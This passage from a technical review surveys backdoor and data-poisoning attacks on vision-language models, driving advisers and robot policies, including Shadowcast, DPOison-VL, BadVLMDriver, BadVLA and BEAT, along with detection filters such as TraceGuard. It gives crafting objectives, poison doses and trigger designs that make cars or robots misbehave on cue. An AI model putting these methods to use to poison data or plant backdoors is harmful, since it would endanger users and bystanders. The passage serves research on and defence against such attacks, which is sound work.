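Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives *L* of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it unchanged. With 250 poisoned examples, *L* can't exceed about 0.14, however much clean data there is.

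The experiments broadly agree with this. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. The formula doesn't cover every case, though, since Gemma-3-4b-it learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

Nobody has shown this effect in a vision-language assistant, but the paired triggers in *BackdoorVLM* seem to involve the same ambiguity. The word and the patch always appeared together until the researchers added examples with only one of them, which taught LLaVA-1.5 to require VL-Trojan's patch as well as the word. A lack of contrast probably does not explain why the plain patch failed as the only trigger at 1%, because the 20,000 clean examples already included conversations without the patch from the collection that supplied most of the poisoned ones.

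The effect could mislead a developer who checks a suspicious batch of images by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. The model might show no sign of a backdoor, then acquire one when the developer mixes the batch with ordinary data of the same kind. NSA's suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones could backfire in the same way if the two closely resemble each other.

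## Can poisoned examples pass as correct and spread misinformation?

Most of the poisoned examples described so far would look wrong to anyone who read them. Shadowcast, the triggerless attack that made LLaVA-1.5 praise junk food, avoids this problem because each picture matches its description. Xu and colleagues presented it in 2024 as the first stealthy poisoning attack on vision-language models.

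### How a picture of fruit teaches a model about burgers

The attacker chooses two concepts. The original concept is what users' photographs will show, here a burger and fries, and the destination concept is how the attacker wants the model to describe them, here as healthy food. Every poisoned example starts as a photograph of the destination concept, such as a platter of fruit with a bowl of almonds.

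The description must be true of the platter and also discuss health. The model being poisoned would learn nothing about nutrition from an accurate caption that only listed the grapefruit and limes. Xu and colleagues therefore had one model describe the picture and another rewrite the description to emphasize vitamins, fibre and protein.

Next, the attacker alters the photograph. Let *I_d* be the photograph of fruit, *I_o* a photograph of a burger, and *F* the vision encoder. The attacker looks for an altered picture *I_p* that solves

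$$\min_{I_p}\ \|F(I_p)-F(I_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I_p-I_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An optimiser changes the pixels of the fruit photograph step by step to minimise the distance between the encoder's output for the altered picture and its output for the burger. No pixel may differ from the original photograph by more than ε, which Xu and colleagues set to a few per cent of the brightness range, and the optimiser trims any change that exceeds this limit. This took 86 seconds per picture on one graphics card, so 50 pictures would take a little over an hour.

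Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image 336 pixels wide and high, with three colour channels, has about 339,000 brightness values. If a tiny change to each value moves the encoder's output slightly towards its output for the burger image, the total shift can be large even though a person sees at most faint noise.

When the developer trains on the pair, the frozen encoder turns the altered picture into something close to a burger's image tokens. If *x* is the instruction and *y_d* is the description of the fruit, then

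$$-\log p(y_d \mid x, F(I_p)) \;\approx\; -\log p(y_d \mid x, F(I_o))$$

The right-hand side is the loss on a photograph of a burger captioned with praise for its vitamins, a crude pair that a reviewer would reject. The rest of the model receives only the encoder's output, so it can barely distinguish the two pairs. A frozen encoder makes small triggers harder to learn, but it helps Shadowcast because training cannot change the encoder to separate the altered fruit from a real burger.

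When asked whether a photographed meal of a burger and fries was healthy, LLaVA-1.5 trained on clean data warned about calories, unhealthy fats and sodium. The poisoned version called the meal healthy because it contained tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, which are rich in vitamins and fibre. It seems to have recognised plausible burger ingredients and learned to praise them, since it did not describe a fruit platter. In another answer it said a burger meal contained broccoli, so the poison probably also distorted what the model recognised.

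### Fifty pictures among 3,500

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus 5 to 200 poisoned pairs. They ran four tasks and tested each poisoned model on 200 new photographs of the original concept.

| What the user's photograph shows | False answer | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | The answer names Biden and not Trump |
| A check engine light | A low fuel light | The answer names the fuel light and not the engine light |
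| A burger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | GPT-3.5 judges that the answer calls the food healthy |
| Children playing video games | An activity good for physical health | GPT-3.5 judges that the answer calls the activity good for physical health |

On the first two tasks, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with 30 poisoned pairs. With 50 pairs, or 1.4% of the clean set, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on the Trump task and more than 80% on the engine light task. With about the same amount of poison, a second model, MiniGPT-v2, gave the false answer more than half the time on all four tasks. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on two general tests of image question answering, as expected if the errors concern a single subject.

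These doses are small compared with those in *BackdoorVLM*, where 200 examples were too few for a small patch to work reliably. Shadowcast changes the encoder's output for the whole picture, which gives the rest of the model a much stronger signal than a patch does. But Xu and colleagues always used 3,500 clean examples, so their results don't show whether 50 pairs would be enough among the 665,000 examples that trained LLaVA-1.5.

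For the "junk food" test, the researchers collected photographs by searching for hamburgers and fries, so the result doesn't show whether the poisoned model would also recommend other junk food, such as doughnuts.

### Other models and compressed pictures

An attacker may not know which vision encoder the developer uses. To test whether poisoning still works in that case, Xu and colleagues prepared poisoned pictures on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then used them to poison LLaVA-1.5. The attack got weaker but generally still worked, and success rose with the number of poisoned pairs. The exception was the junk food task with pictures prepared on MiniGPT-v2. Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the known fact that a picture altered to fool one vision model often fools others.

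VL-Trojan's optimised trigger transferred much less well between CLIP encoders of different sizes. One possible reason is that Shadowcast's pictures imitate burgers, which every encoder has to represent, while VL-Trojan's pattern has no meaning outside the encoder it was optimised on.

Developers often resize and crop pictures during training, and websites compress them, either of which could damage a pattern of small pixel changes. In the tests, the attack still worked on all four tasks after random resizing and cropping, and on three after JPEG compression. Preparing the poisoned pictures with these steps in mind made the attack more effective in most cases. A web platform that recompresses every upload would therefore not reliably remove this kind of poison.

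The attack also produced false answers when Xu and colleagues asked about each subject in three ways, using wording that did not appear in the training data.

### Did the answers persuade anyone?

The Trump and engine-light tasks make the model misname something. The other two are meant to make it argue for a false claim, which Xu and colleagues consider more insidious because a fluent argument could change what a user believes. This kind of attack is also harder to measure.

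Xu and colleagues gave each question and answer to GPT-3.5 and asked whether the answer made the attacker's claim, because a search for the word "healthy" would also match "this is not healthy". On 270 answers per task, GPT-3.5 agreed with human raters 99% of the time. Neither GPT-3.5 nor the raters saw the picture when judging the answers, so the success rate measures how often the vision-language model made the claim, not whether its argument fitted the picture.

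In the video game task, the model trained only on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health in response to about half of the test photographs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack can sway a model even on subjects where it started out neutral. But the high starting rate also limits how much the poison can raise it. If a poisoned model praised gaming in response to 80% of the photographs, the poison would account for only about 30 percentage points. Burgers make a better test, because the clean model's sample answers firmly called them unhealthy.

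Some of the video game answers show that the attack can change the opinion a model gives without making it misidentify the activity. The poisoned pairs showed children playing football and similar outdoor games, with text about the benefits of exercise. One poisoned model's answer still identified the activity as a video game, stated that it could improve coordination and reflexes, and recommended balancing screen time with other activities. A parent might find that more convincing than a claim that the child was playing football.

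Eleven people also rated answers from a clean model and from models trained with 50 and 100 poisoned pairs, scoring coherence and relevance to the picture on scales from 1 to 5. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent and mostly relevant, with a small drop in relevance for junk food.

These ratings don't show that anyone was persuaded. Participants could see from the survey's title that they were evaluating poisoned models, and they were instructed to ignore factual errors about the target concept. An answer that called junk food healthy because it contained cucumber was supposed to score highly for relevance if the picture did contain cucumber. Three raters assessed each model on each task, but they read different sets of 30 answers, so their agreement can't be measured. To test persuasion, researchers would have to show the answers to people who didn't know about the attack and compare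 their beliefs with those of people who saw honest answers.

Junk food may also be a poor choice for this test, since most people already know that a burger and fries isn't health food. The engine-light attack could do more harm, even though Xu and colleagues classify it as simple mislabelling. A driver who asks what a warning light means probably doesn't know, and if told "low fuel" may fill the tank and keep driving with a faulty engine.

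### Why the same attack scored 0%

*BackdoorVLM*, by contrast, reports a 0.0% success rate for its version of Shadowcast on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The training data combined 20,000 clean examples with 200 photographs of bananas, altered to make the encoder represent them as cars. According to the benchmark, Shadowcast failed because it was designed for swaps between similar things, such as two politicians, and does not carry over to swaps between unrelated categories.

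The category might matter because a clean-label attacker can only write text that is true of the visible picture. An accurate caption can describe Joe Biden in a suit behind a podium, and the model can reuse nearly all of it for a photograph of Donald Trump. But no ordinary photograph supports "The banana is stopped at a traffic light", the kind of answer the benchmark counts as a success. The benchmark's other attacks could train on such sentences directly because their text did not have to be true.

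The clean data may matter just as much. *BackdoorVLM* included correctly described cars so that the model wouldn't confuse cars with bananas when no trigger was present. Shadowcast, however, has no trigger. Its altered bananas and the real cars produce similar image tokens with contradictory answers, so the model should learn the more common answer, as models do when they can't detect a trigger. With 200 altered bananas and 1,800 real cars, for example, it would learn to give "banana" a probability of about 10% at most.

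Xu and colleagues' 3,500 general descriptions probably included few photographs of Donald Trump or of engine lights, so little in the data contradicted the poisoned examples. This suggests that Shadowcast works best on subjects that the developer's own data rarely cover. Adding correctly described photographs of burgers to the clean set and measuring how quickly the attack weakens would test this. Clean examples strengthened the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' digit experiment, but that attack had a trigger that distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones. Shadowcast has no trigger, so clean examples should weaken it.

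Other results suggest the category explanation is incomplete. Guo and colleagues used Shadowcast at a 5% poison rate to make four models replace people with dogs, and it succeeded in 56% to 66% of tests. That swap also crosses categories, although they measured its success on images that carried a trigger, which the original attack does not need. The benchmark also optimised each picture for only half as many steps as Xu and colleagues did, so its bananas may have resembled cars less closely.

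### Poisoning with correct preferences

After instruction tuning, many developers train the model further on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked this stage using only correct preferences.

They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for this stage. Each example has an image *I*, a question *x*, a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*. The method compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy from before this stage, π_ref, and minimises

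$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I,x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I,x)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

One poisoned example shows a green traffic light and asks what colour it is. The preferred answer is "green" and the rejected answer is "red". A reviewer would approve both the picture and the ranking. But the attacker has slightly altered the pixels, and after training the model calls real red lights green.

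Instead of imitating another picture's features, Jian and Yang's changes control the direction in which the example pushes the model's weights. Let *T*(θ) measure how strongly a model with weights θ prefers the true answer to the false one on unaltered photographs of red lights. Let *g_t* be the gradient of *T*, the direction in which it rises fastest, and *g_p* the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned examples. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η*g_p*, so the poisoned examples change *T* as follows:

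$$T(\theta - \eta g_p) \approx T(\theta) - \eta\, g_t \cdot g_p$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, every step that teaches the model to call a green light green also makes it less likely to call a red light red. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to align the gradients. This requires a copy of the whole model, whereas Shadowcast needs only the encoder. If the model is open, though, anyone can download its weights.

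Jian and Yang trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 12,283 clean preference pairs plus poisoned ones. The table lists the number of poisoned pairs as a percentage of the clean ones and shows how often the model gave the false answer.

| Poisoned examples | Trump named as Biden (2%) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
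| Correct pairs, random noise in the pictures | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct pairs, pictures altered by feature matching | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct pairs, pictures altered by gradient matching | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered pictures with the preferred and rejected answers swapped | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Gradient matching did about as well as openly swapping the answers, which a reviewer could spot. The model also kept its accuracy on the attacker's subject and described 97.2% of green lights correctly. The attack worked on larger models too, and size gave no consistent protection. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL resisted the traffic-light attack better than the smaller version but was more vulnerable to the car-colour attack.

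The feature-matching row uses Shadowcast's method, which failed even though each pair of concepts was closely related. Jian and Yang suggest that feature matching is less effective in preference training because answers carry finer distinctions than class labels, but their table suggests another explanation. If feature matching had worked perfectly, an altered picture of Biden would have looked to the backbone like a picture of Trump, with "Biden" as the preferred answer. Training on it would then have had the same effect as swapping the answers on real photographs of Trump, which succeeded 83.8% of the time. The alteration therefore probably failed to bring the features close enough. Qwen3-VL passes features from several depths of its encoder to the language model, which may make imitating another picture harder than it was with LLaVA-1.5.

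A careful developer might still notice the poison. Poisoning 2% of the clean set takes about 250 pairs, and 5% takes about 600. In the traffic-light attack, every pair contains the same question about the same kind of object. Each pair is correct, but several hundred of them would look odd in a dataset of general descriptions.

### Changing the picture and nothing else

In Shadowcast, the attacker alters the images and writes their descriptions. CBV, an attack by Guo and colleagues, keeps the original captions but needs a trigger when the model is in use.

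The trigger is a faint pattern, optimised so that adding it to any picture moves CLIP's output away from the picture's correct caption. An image generator makes each poisoned example by redrawing the most important region of a clean picture so that its features resemble those of a picture carrying the trigger. The pattern isn't pasted onto the training picture, and the caption stays the same. After training, the model is meant to describe people as dogs when the trigger is present.

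In captioning tests on LLaVA-1.5, CBV succeeded 85.77% of the time, compared with 57.81% for Shadowcast. Five older clean-label methods, designed for image or video classification, reached no more than 11.54%. Guo and colleagues argue that those methods only have to capture a picture's class, while captions require much richer information.

The choice of trigger mattered less than how the poisoned pictures were made. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, CBV still succeeded 78.40% of the time on captions, compared with 84.27% for the optimised pattern. Because CBV redraws part of the picture, its poisoned images can look natural while differing a lot from the originals. A reviewer who sees only the poisoned copy might miss the changes, but a developer with the original files could find them easily.

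### Would anyone notice?

Xu and colleagues describe Shadowcast's poisoned training pairs as undetectable by human inspection, but they support this with sample pictures. Their eleven raters saw the poisoned models' answers, not the pairs. Guo and colleagues disagree that the changes are well hidden. In their comparison, earlier methods including Shadowcast left visible noise, especially in plain backgrounds. Jian and Yang checked their own pictures with similarity scores and asked a language model whether the content had survived, but neither check is a substitute for asking people.

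The closest test of expert reviewers comes from medicine and concerns a different attack. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies assistants that search a document collection before they answer. The attacker adds false documents to the collection but does not change the model's training data. Two PhD candidates in medicine tried to find the poisoned texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned texts found with the share of flagged texts that were poisoned, was 0.09 when two texts were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were. A perfect score is 1, and a reviewer who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two poisoned ones would score 0.09.

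Two volunteers are too few to say much about doctors in general, and the score is bound to be low when there are only two texts to find. Still, these reviewers were looking for false statements, and a clean-label pair contains none. A medical version of Shadowcast could pair an accurate report of a healthy lung with a scan of that lung, altered so that the encoder represents it like a scan showing pneumonia. A radiologist who checked the pair would agree with the report, but a model trained on such pairs might miss pneumonia in real patients.

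Software can compare thousands of pairs at once. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran four filters on a dataset that contained Shadowcast's poison.

| Filter | How it looks for poison | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Measures how well each picture matches its text | 0% | 5.2% |
| VDC | Uses a vision-language model to look for contradictions between picture and text | 14% | 23.4% |
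| Detect-CLIP | Looks for examples with unusual surroundings among CLIP's features | 50% | 5.0% |
| TraceGuard | Compares each example's neighbours by picture and by text, and looks for recurring phrases | 100% | 7.4% |

The first two filters check each pair separately, and Shadowcast's pairs are designed to pass such checks. A filter based on CLIP found nothing, even though the attack is designed to make a CLIP encoder represent the fruit as a burger. The filter may have used a different version of CLIP, which the altered pixels did not fool. A caption about healthy food also fits a burger fairly well, since both are food. If the filter did use a different version, a developer might be able to find poisoned examples by looking for pictures that two encoders represent very differently.

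TraceGuard relies on similarities among poisoned examples, which are harder for an attacker to hide. A few dozen examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, so they tend to have something in common. The filter finds the pictures most similar to a given picture and checks whether their descriptions are similar too, then repeats the comparison starting from the text. For an altered photograph of fruit, the most similar pictures may include burgers, while the texts most similar to its description are about vitamins. One measure of this mismatch, used alone, found 90% of Shadowcast's pairs.

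The result for CBV is harder to interpret. TraceGuard removed 90% of CBV's poisoned examples, but when Li and colleagues trained a model without any filtering, the attack scored only 4.4%, far below the 80% or more that Guo and colleagues report. After filtering, it scored 6.8%. Li and colleagues' test may differ from the original in ways that weakened the attack, so the low scores don't refute CBV, but they also don't establish whether the filter would stop a working version.

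TraceGuard also removes clean data. In datasets with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from a single source, and 20% in a dataset that mixed several sources. If it performed as well on Xu and colleagues' set of 3,500 clean pairs and 50 poisoned ones, it would remove all 50 poisoned pairs and about 260 clean ones. A developer who only wants a safe model could discard them all, but one who wants to know whether someone attacked the dataset would have to look through about 310 pairs, nearly all of which would look correct.

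## Can an object in the scene or on a screen trigger a harmful action?

Some vision-language models also advise a car, move a robot's arm or press buttons on a phone. In these uses, a wrong output can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a false answer to a question does harm only if someone believes it.

In most poisoning experiments, the attacker adds the trigger to an image file, so every pixel stays as the attacker left it. Someone who wants to fool a car has to put a real object in front of its camera without knowing how far away it will be, or at what angle and in what light the camera will see it. Distance alone matters a lot, because an object's width in the picture halves when its distance doubles. If a balloon 5 metres away covers 16 of the squares that LLaVA-1.5's encoder reads, the same balloon covers only one at 20 metres.

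Real objects also have an advantage for the attacker, because encoders like CLIP were trained on captioned images, and captions mention balloons far more often than faint noise. An attacker who uses a balloon may not need to optimise a pattern for the encoder, whereas Liang and colleagues optimised one for VL-Trojan.

The drawback of using an ordinary object as a trigger is that it also appears without the attacker placing it. If a car braked hard at every traffic cone, its owner would soon notice and have it inspected. The attacker needs an object that is common enough to look innocent but rare enough not to appear in the developer's tests.

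### A pedestrian with a balloon

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) present BadVLMDriver, which they call the first backdoor attack on driving models that works with everyday objects. They consider a car in which a vision-language model takes the camera image and outputs a recommended action in words, such as slowing down, which a conventional planning program turns into control signals. They assume the attacker is the company that supplies the model and therefore controls its training.

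Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to insert a balloon into 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, because photographing one on hundreds of roads would take a long time. They asked the unpoisoned model for the safe action in each scene, then had a language model rewrite the answer to recommend "brake suddenly" or "accelerate suddenly" while keeping the rest consistent with the scene. They also trained on the 3,000 original pictures with their original answers, so half of the examples contained the trigger.

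The table shows how often the backdoored LLaVA-1.5 recommended the dangerous action on 1,000 other nuScenes pictures, with and without the object.

| Object | Brake, object present | Brake, object absent | Accelerate, object present | Accelerate, object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 3.7% | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 0.3% | 89.5% | 1.1% |
| Football | 70.5% | 1.1% | 65.2% | 0.5% |
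| Rose | 67.6% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 1.8% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 0.9% | 57.8% | 2.1% |

A second model, MiniGPT-4, gave the dangerous advice on 57.1% to 78.7% of triggered pictures. Ni and colleagues suggest the attack worked less well on this model because its language model stays frozen during fine-tuning.

The same editing software produced the training pictures and the triggered test pictures, so the model could have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the object. To check this, Ni and colleagues collected real photographs, including 100 of people holding balloons. The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs, which is good evidence that it had learned to recognise the balloon. It sometimes failed in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. The photographs show objects at varying distances, but the results are not broken down by distance,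 so it is unclear how close a car would have to be. They measured false activations on ordinary road scenes, so it is also unclear how the model would respond to a red umbrella or a balloon of another colour.

Even a false activation rate of 1.1% would produce about 40 false instructions to accelerate every hour if the car queried the model once a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would probably come in clusters, but a road test should still reveal them. Frequent queries also help the attacker, because a car approaching a balloon captures it in many frames and one dangerous answer may be enough.

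### Graffiti or a change of language?

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used graffiti as a trigger because it fits into a city street. They used an image generator to add it to walls and barriers in nuScenes scenes, and translated the question from English into Chinese. The model was supposed to give the attacker's output only when it received both the graffiti and the Chinese question.

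The paper's summary reports 90% success and no false positives with 10% poison. The 90% is an average over three poison rates on the larger of two models, and at 10% poison the attack succeeded every time. The target, which the paper calls DriveVLM, was smaller than that name suggests. The paper cites a lightweight question-answering model by Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, whose two versions use language models of 235 million and 769 million parameters. Ni and colleagues use the same name for a different driving system.

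Wang and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two triggers.

| Language model | Trigger | 2.5% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Smaller | Graffiti alone | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Smaller | Chinese alone | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Larger | Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Larger | Graffiti alone | 5% | 10% | 20% |
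| Larger | Chinese alone | 95% | 90% | 100% |

The change of language caused most of the attack's effect. At a 2.5% poisoning rate with graffiti as the only trigger, the larger model gave the attacker's output on 5% of triggered examples and 6.15% of clean ones, so the graffiti had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the frozen CLIP encoder, which they say is robust to local changes in texture. *BackdoorVLM* also found that text had a stronger effect than images.

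Every success rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 triggered examples. If that was the test size, the difference between 60% and 75% is three answers.

The false-positive rate is measured on clean examples, which have neither trigger. Wang and colleagues don't report how the model trained on both triggers responds to a Chinese question about a street without graffiti. In *BackdoorVLM*, a model trained on a word and a plain patch together reacted to the word alone. If that happened here, any passenger who spoke to the car in Chinese could set off the backdoor.

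### Between the advice and the brakes

Neither driving experiment put a model in control of a car. Ni and colleagues gave a model single pictures and read its written advice. Wang and colleagues digitally added graffiti to recorded scenes and scored a model's answers about them. Neither group included the planning program, other sensors or automatic emergency braking that might prevent bad advice from causing an accident.

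Those safeguards would probably not work equally well against both of Ni and colleagues' payloads. Emergency braking is meant to stop a car before it hits something, so it might override an instruction to accelerate towards a child. It would probably not override an instruction to brake, although sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. The braking payload may therefore be harder to block, even though it sounds milder.

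A more realistic test would run the backdoored model in a loop with the planner and the other sensors, so that each action changed the next image. The car might recover after one bad instruction, or get closer to the trigger and receive another.

### Robots that fail on cue

Robot researchers have gone further, because simulators let them cheaply run the whole loop of seeing and acting. A vision-language-action model receives a camera picture and an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs a small movement. For the robot arms in *BadVLA* (2025), the movement is encoded as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the model outputs the next movement, sometimes hundreds of times in one task.

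The attacker in *BadVLA* trains the model on a customer's behalf and can change any part of it. The training has two stages. The first changes only the part that processes images, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\|^2$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's features for a clean input, *x̃* is the same input with the trigger, and *f*_ref gives the original model's features. The first term keeps the features of clean pictures where they were, and the second pushes the features of triggered pictures away from them. The similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means the features point the same way.

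In the second stage, the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The rest never learns to handle the displaced features, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears. Anyone inspecting the data for this longer stage would find no poison.

The researchers tested OpenVLA, an open robot model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Their triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The original model completed 93.3% to 98.3% of the tasks with a trigger in view, so the triggers themselves did not hinder it. The backdoored models completed 93.3% to 100% of the tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it.

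The attack success rate combines both effects:

$$\left(1-\frac{s_{\text{trigger}}}{\hat{s}_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{s_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{s}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *s* is the backdoored model's task success, *ŝ* is the original model's, and the result is capped at 100%. On one set of tasks with the mug as the trigger, the backdoored model completed 100.0% without the trigger and 5.0% with it, while the original model completed 98.3% and 95.0%. These rates give a result of 96.4%. The averages for the three triggers ranged from 96.1% to 98.3%.

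The attack counted as a success here if the robot failed its task. The arm started normally, then drifted off course and missed the object, but it did not do anything the attacker had chosen. *TRAP* (2026), which studies attacks that leave the robot's model unchanged, distinguishes this kind of disruption from backdoors that make a robot pursue the attacker's goal.

*BadVLA* tried ordinary data poisoning by pairing triggered pictures with random movements, but the attack failed because the resulting robot could not complete any task, with or without the trigger. The cause was probably the random movements, which give the model nothing consistent to learn, rather than something particular to robots. Later researchers got a real arm to follow a consistent harmful routine by poisoning about 1% of the training data.

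Other groups have supported the simulated results. The benchmark *AttackVLA* (2025) reran the attack on several models and reported nearly 100% success with both a patch and a red mug as triggers. In its tests of a different attack, TabVLA, a trigger word again worked better than a visual trigger.

*FlipVLA* (2026) changed 68 bits in the weights of a robot model, GR00T N1.7, without poisoning any data. With a red mug in the scene, the robot's success fell from 380 of 400 simulated attempts to 30. With distractors instead of the mug, its success rate stayed within 0.75 percentage points of the original, so clutter alone did not cause the failures.

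### What a near-miss teaches

A near-miss is a training example that looks almost exactly like a triggered one but lacks the trigger and is paired with normal behaviour. Ni and colleagues used their original road pictures as near-misses. When they left these out, LLaVA-1.5 recommended the dangerous action on at least 96.3% of ordinary scenes. Replacing the rewritten answers with one fixed sentence also caused false activations, on 34.9% to 82.7% of scenes, perhaps because the model learned to repeat the sentence whatever the image showed.

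In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) used a separate stage of training for near-misses. They backdoored vision-language models that choose actions such as "grasp" or "open" for simulated household robots. In one simulator, the backdoor is meant to make a robot that sees a knife abandon its task, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In the other, the robot is meant to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

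The researchers first fine-tuned the models on a mixture of normal and attack demonstrations. To make the attack demonstrations, they let a model carry out an ordinary task until the trigger came into view, when a simple program took over. The backdoored models often switched to the attack behavior when no trigger was present. InternVL3 did so in 81.3% of the trigger-free tests in one simulator.

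This probably happens for the same reason that Clarke and colleagues' network misread unpatched digits. The attack examples can differ from the normal ones in more than the trigger, such as in the room or the stage of the task. Zhan and colleagues therefore replayed the same actions in the same room without the trigger, which gave them two pictures that shared a history and differed only in the trigger. In the second stage, they trained the model to prefer the attack for the picture with the trigger and the normal action for the one without it, using a version of the preference loss that Jian and Yang poisoned.

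A toy calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why this works. Let the model's preference for the attack be *a* + *c* when the knife is visible and *c* when it is not. The number *a* is the effect of the knife, and *c* is the effect of everything else, such as the room. On a triggered example alone, the loss is log(1 + *e*^−(*a*+*c*)), and the model can reduce it by raising *c* without ever looking for a knife. On a matched pair, the loss is

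$$\log\left(1+e^{-(a+c)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{c}\right)$$

Raising *c* now reduces the first term but increases the second. The loss is lowest at *c* = −*a*/2, where it equals 2 log(1 + *e*^(−*a*/2)). This minimum is 1.39 if the model ignores the knife (*a* = 0), and it falls only as *a* grows. Unmatched normal examples from other rooms would not have the same effect, because the model could fit them by learning to recognise the rooms.

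The table compares the models before and after the near-miss stage.

| Model and simulator | False activations | Attack success | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% → 0.0% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 10% → 18% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% → 0.0% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 17% → 34% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% → 0.0% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 11% → 23% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% → 0.0% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 16% → 26% |

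The near-misses improved the robots on every measure. Their normal performance slightly exceeded that of models fine-tuned only on normal demonstrations, so a customer comparing the two would choose the backdoored model. The models without the backdoor completed between 17% and 32% of their tasks.

All of these robots performed poorly on household tasks, and they completed the attack far more often than their real tasks. The attack is a single task repeated many times in the training data, whereas the normal tasks vary. In the knife simulator, the robot sometimes reacted to the trigger but failed to complete the attack because it made a navigation or grasping error. A more capable robot would presumably carry out the attack more reliably.

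The backdoor also activated 92.3% of the time when Zhan and colleagues put knives in unfamiliar places (bathrooms, gardens and supermarkets). But the simulator used for the knife tests draws labelled boxes around relevant objects, which makes a knife much easier to spot. The vase simulator had no boxes, and there the models often missed small or partly hidden vases.

Vases of different shapes also set off the backdoor. This makes the attack easier to carry out, because many homes already contain a vase. It also makes the attack easier to discover, because a developer testing the robot in a furnished house might see it smash something. A small amount of clean fine-tuning removed this backdoor, while the one in *BadVLA* mostly survived further training on new tasks.

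### Robots in the physical world

Zhan and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, but *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm with an ordinary colour camera. The researchers fine-tuned the model π0.5 for four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a blue bowl. Each task had 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction and place the cup on a white plate.

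With the cup present, the robot arm put an object nobody had mentioned on a plate in 46 of 80 trials, and the rate for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 70%. The arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials, but that figure exaggerates the attack's effect because it also failed 32 of 80 trials without the cup. The 46 trials are much better evidence, since a robot would hardly ever place an unmentioned object neatly on a plate by accident.

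Two poisoned demonstrations can provide hundreds of movements to train on. The arm acts 20 times a second, so a ten-second demonstration would include 200 movements. Across the four tasks, the model was trained on eight poisoned demonstrations in total, all ending with the same cup on the same plate.

*FlowHijack* (2026) tested subtler triggers on real robots, including an open drawer, a marker without its cap, a white bag in the background and a person wearing a plaid shirt. It reports that the robots performed well without the trigger and consistently failed when it was present. A plaid shirt would not arouse suspicion, but any visitor might wear one, so the attacker would have little control over when the robot failed. That might not matter to someone who only wanted to make a competitor's robots look unreliable.

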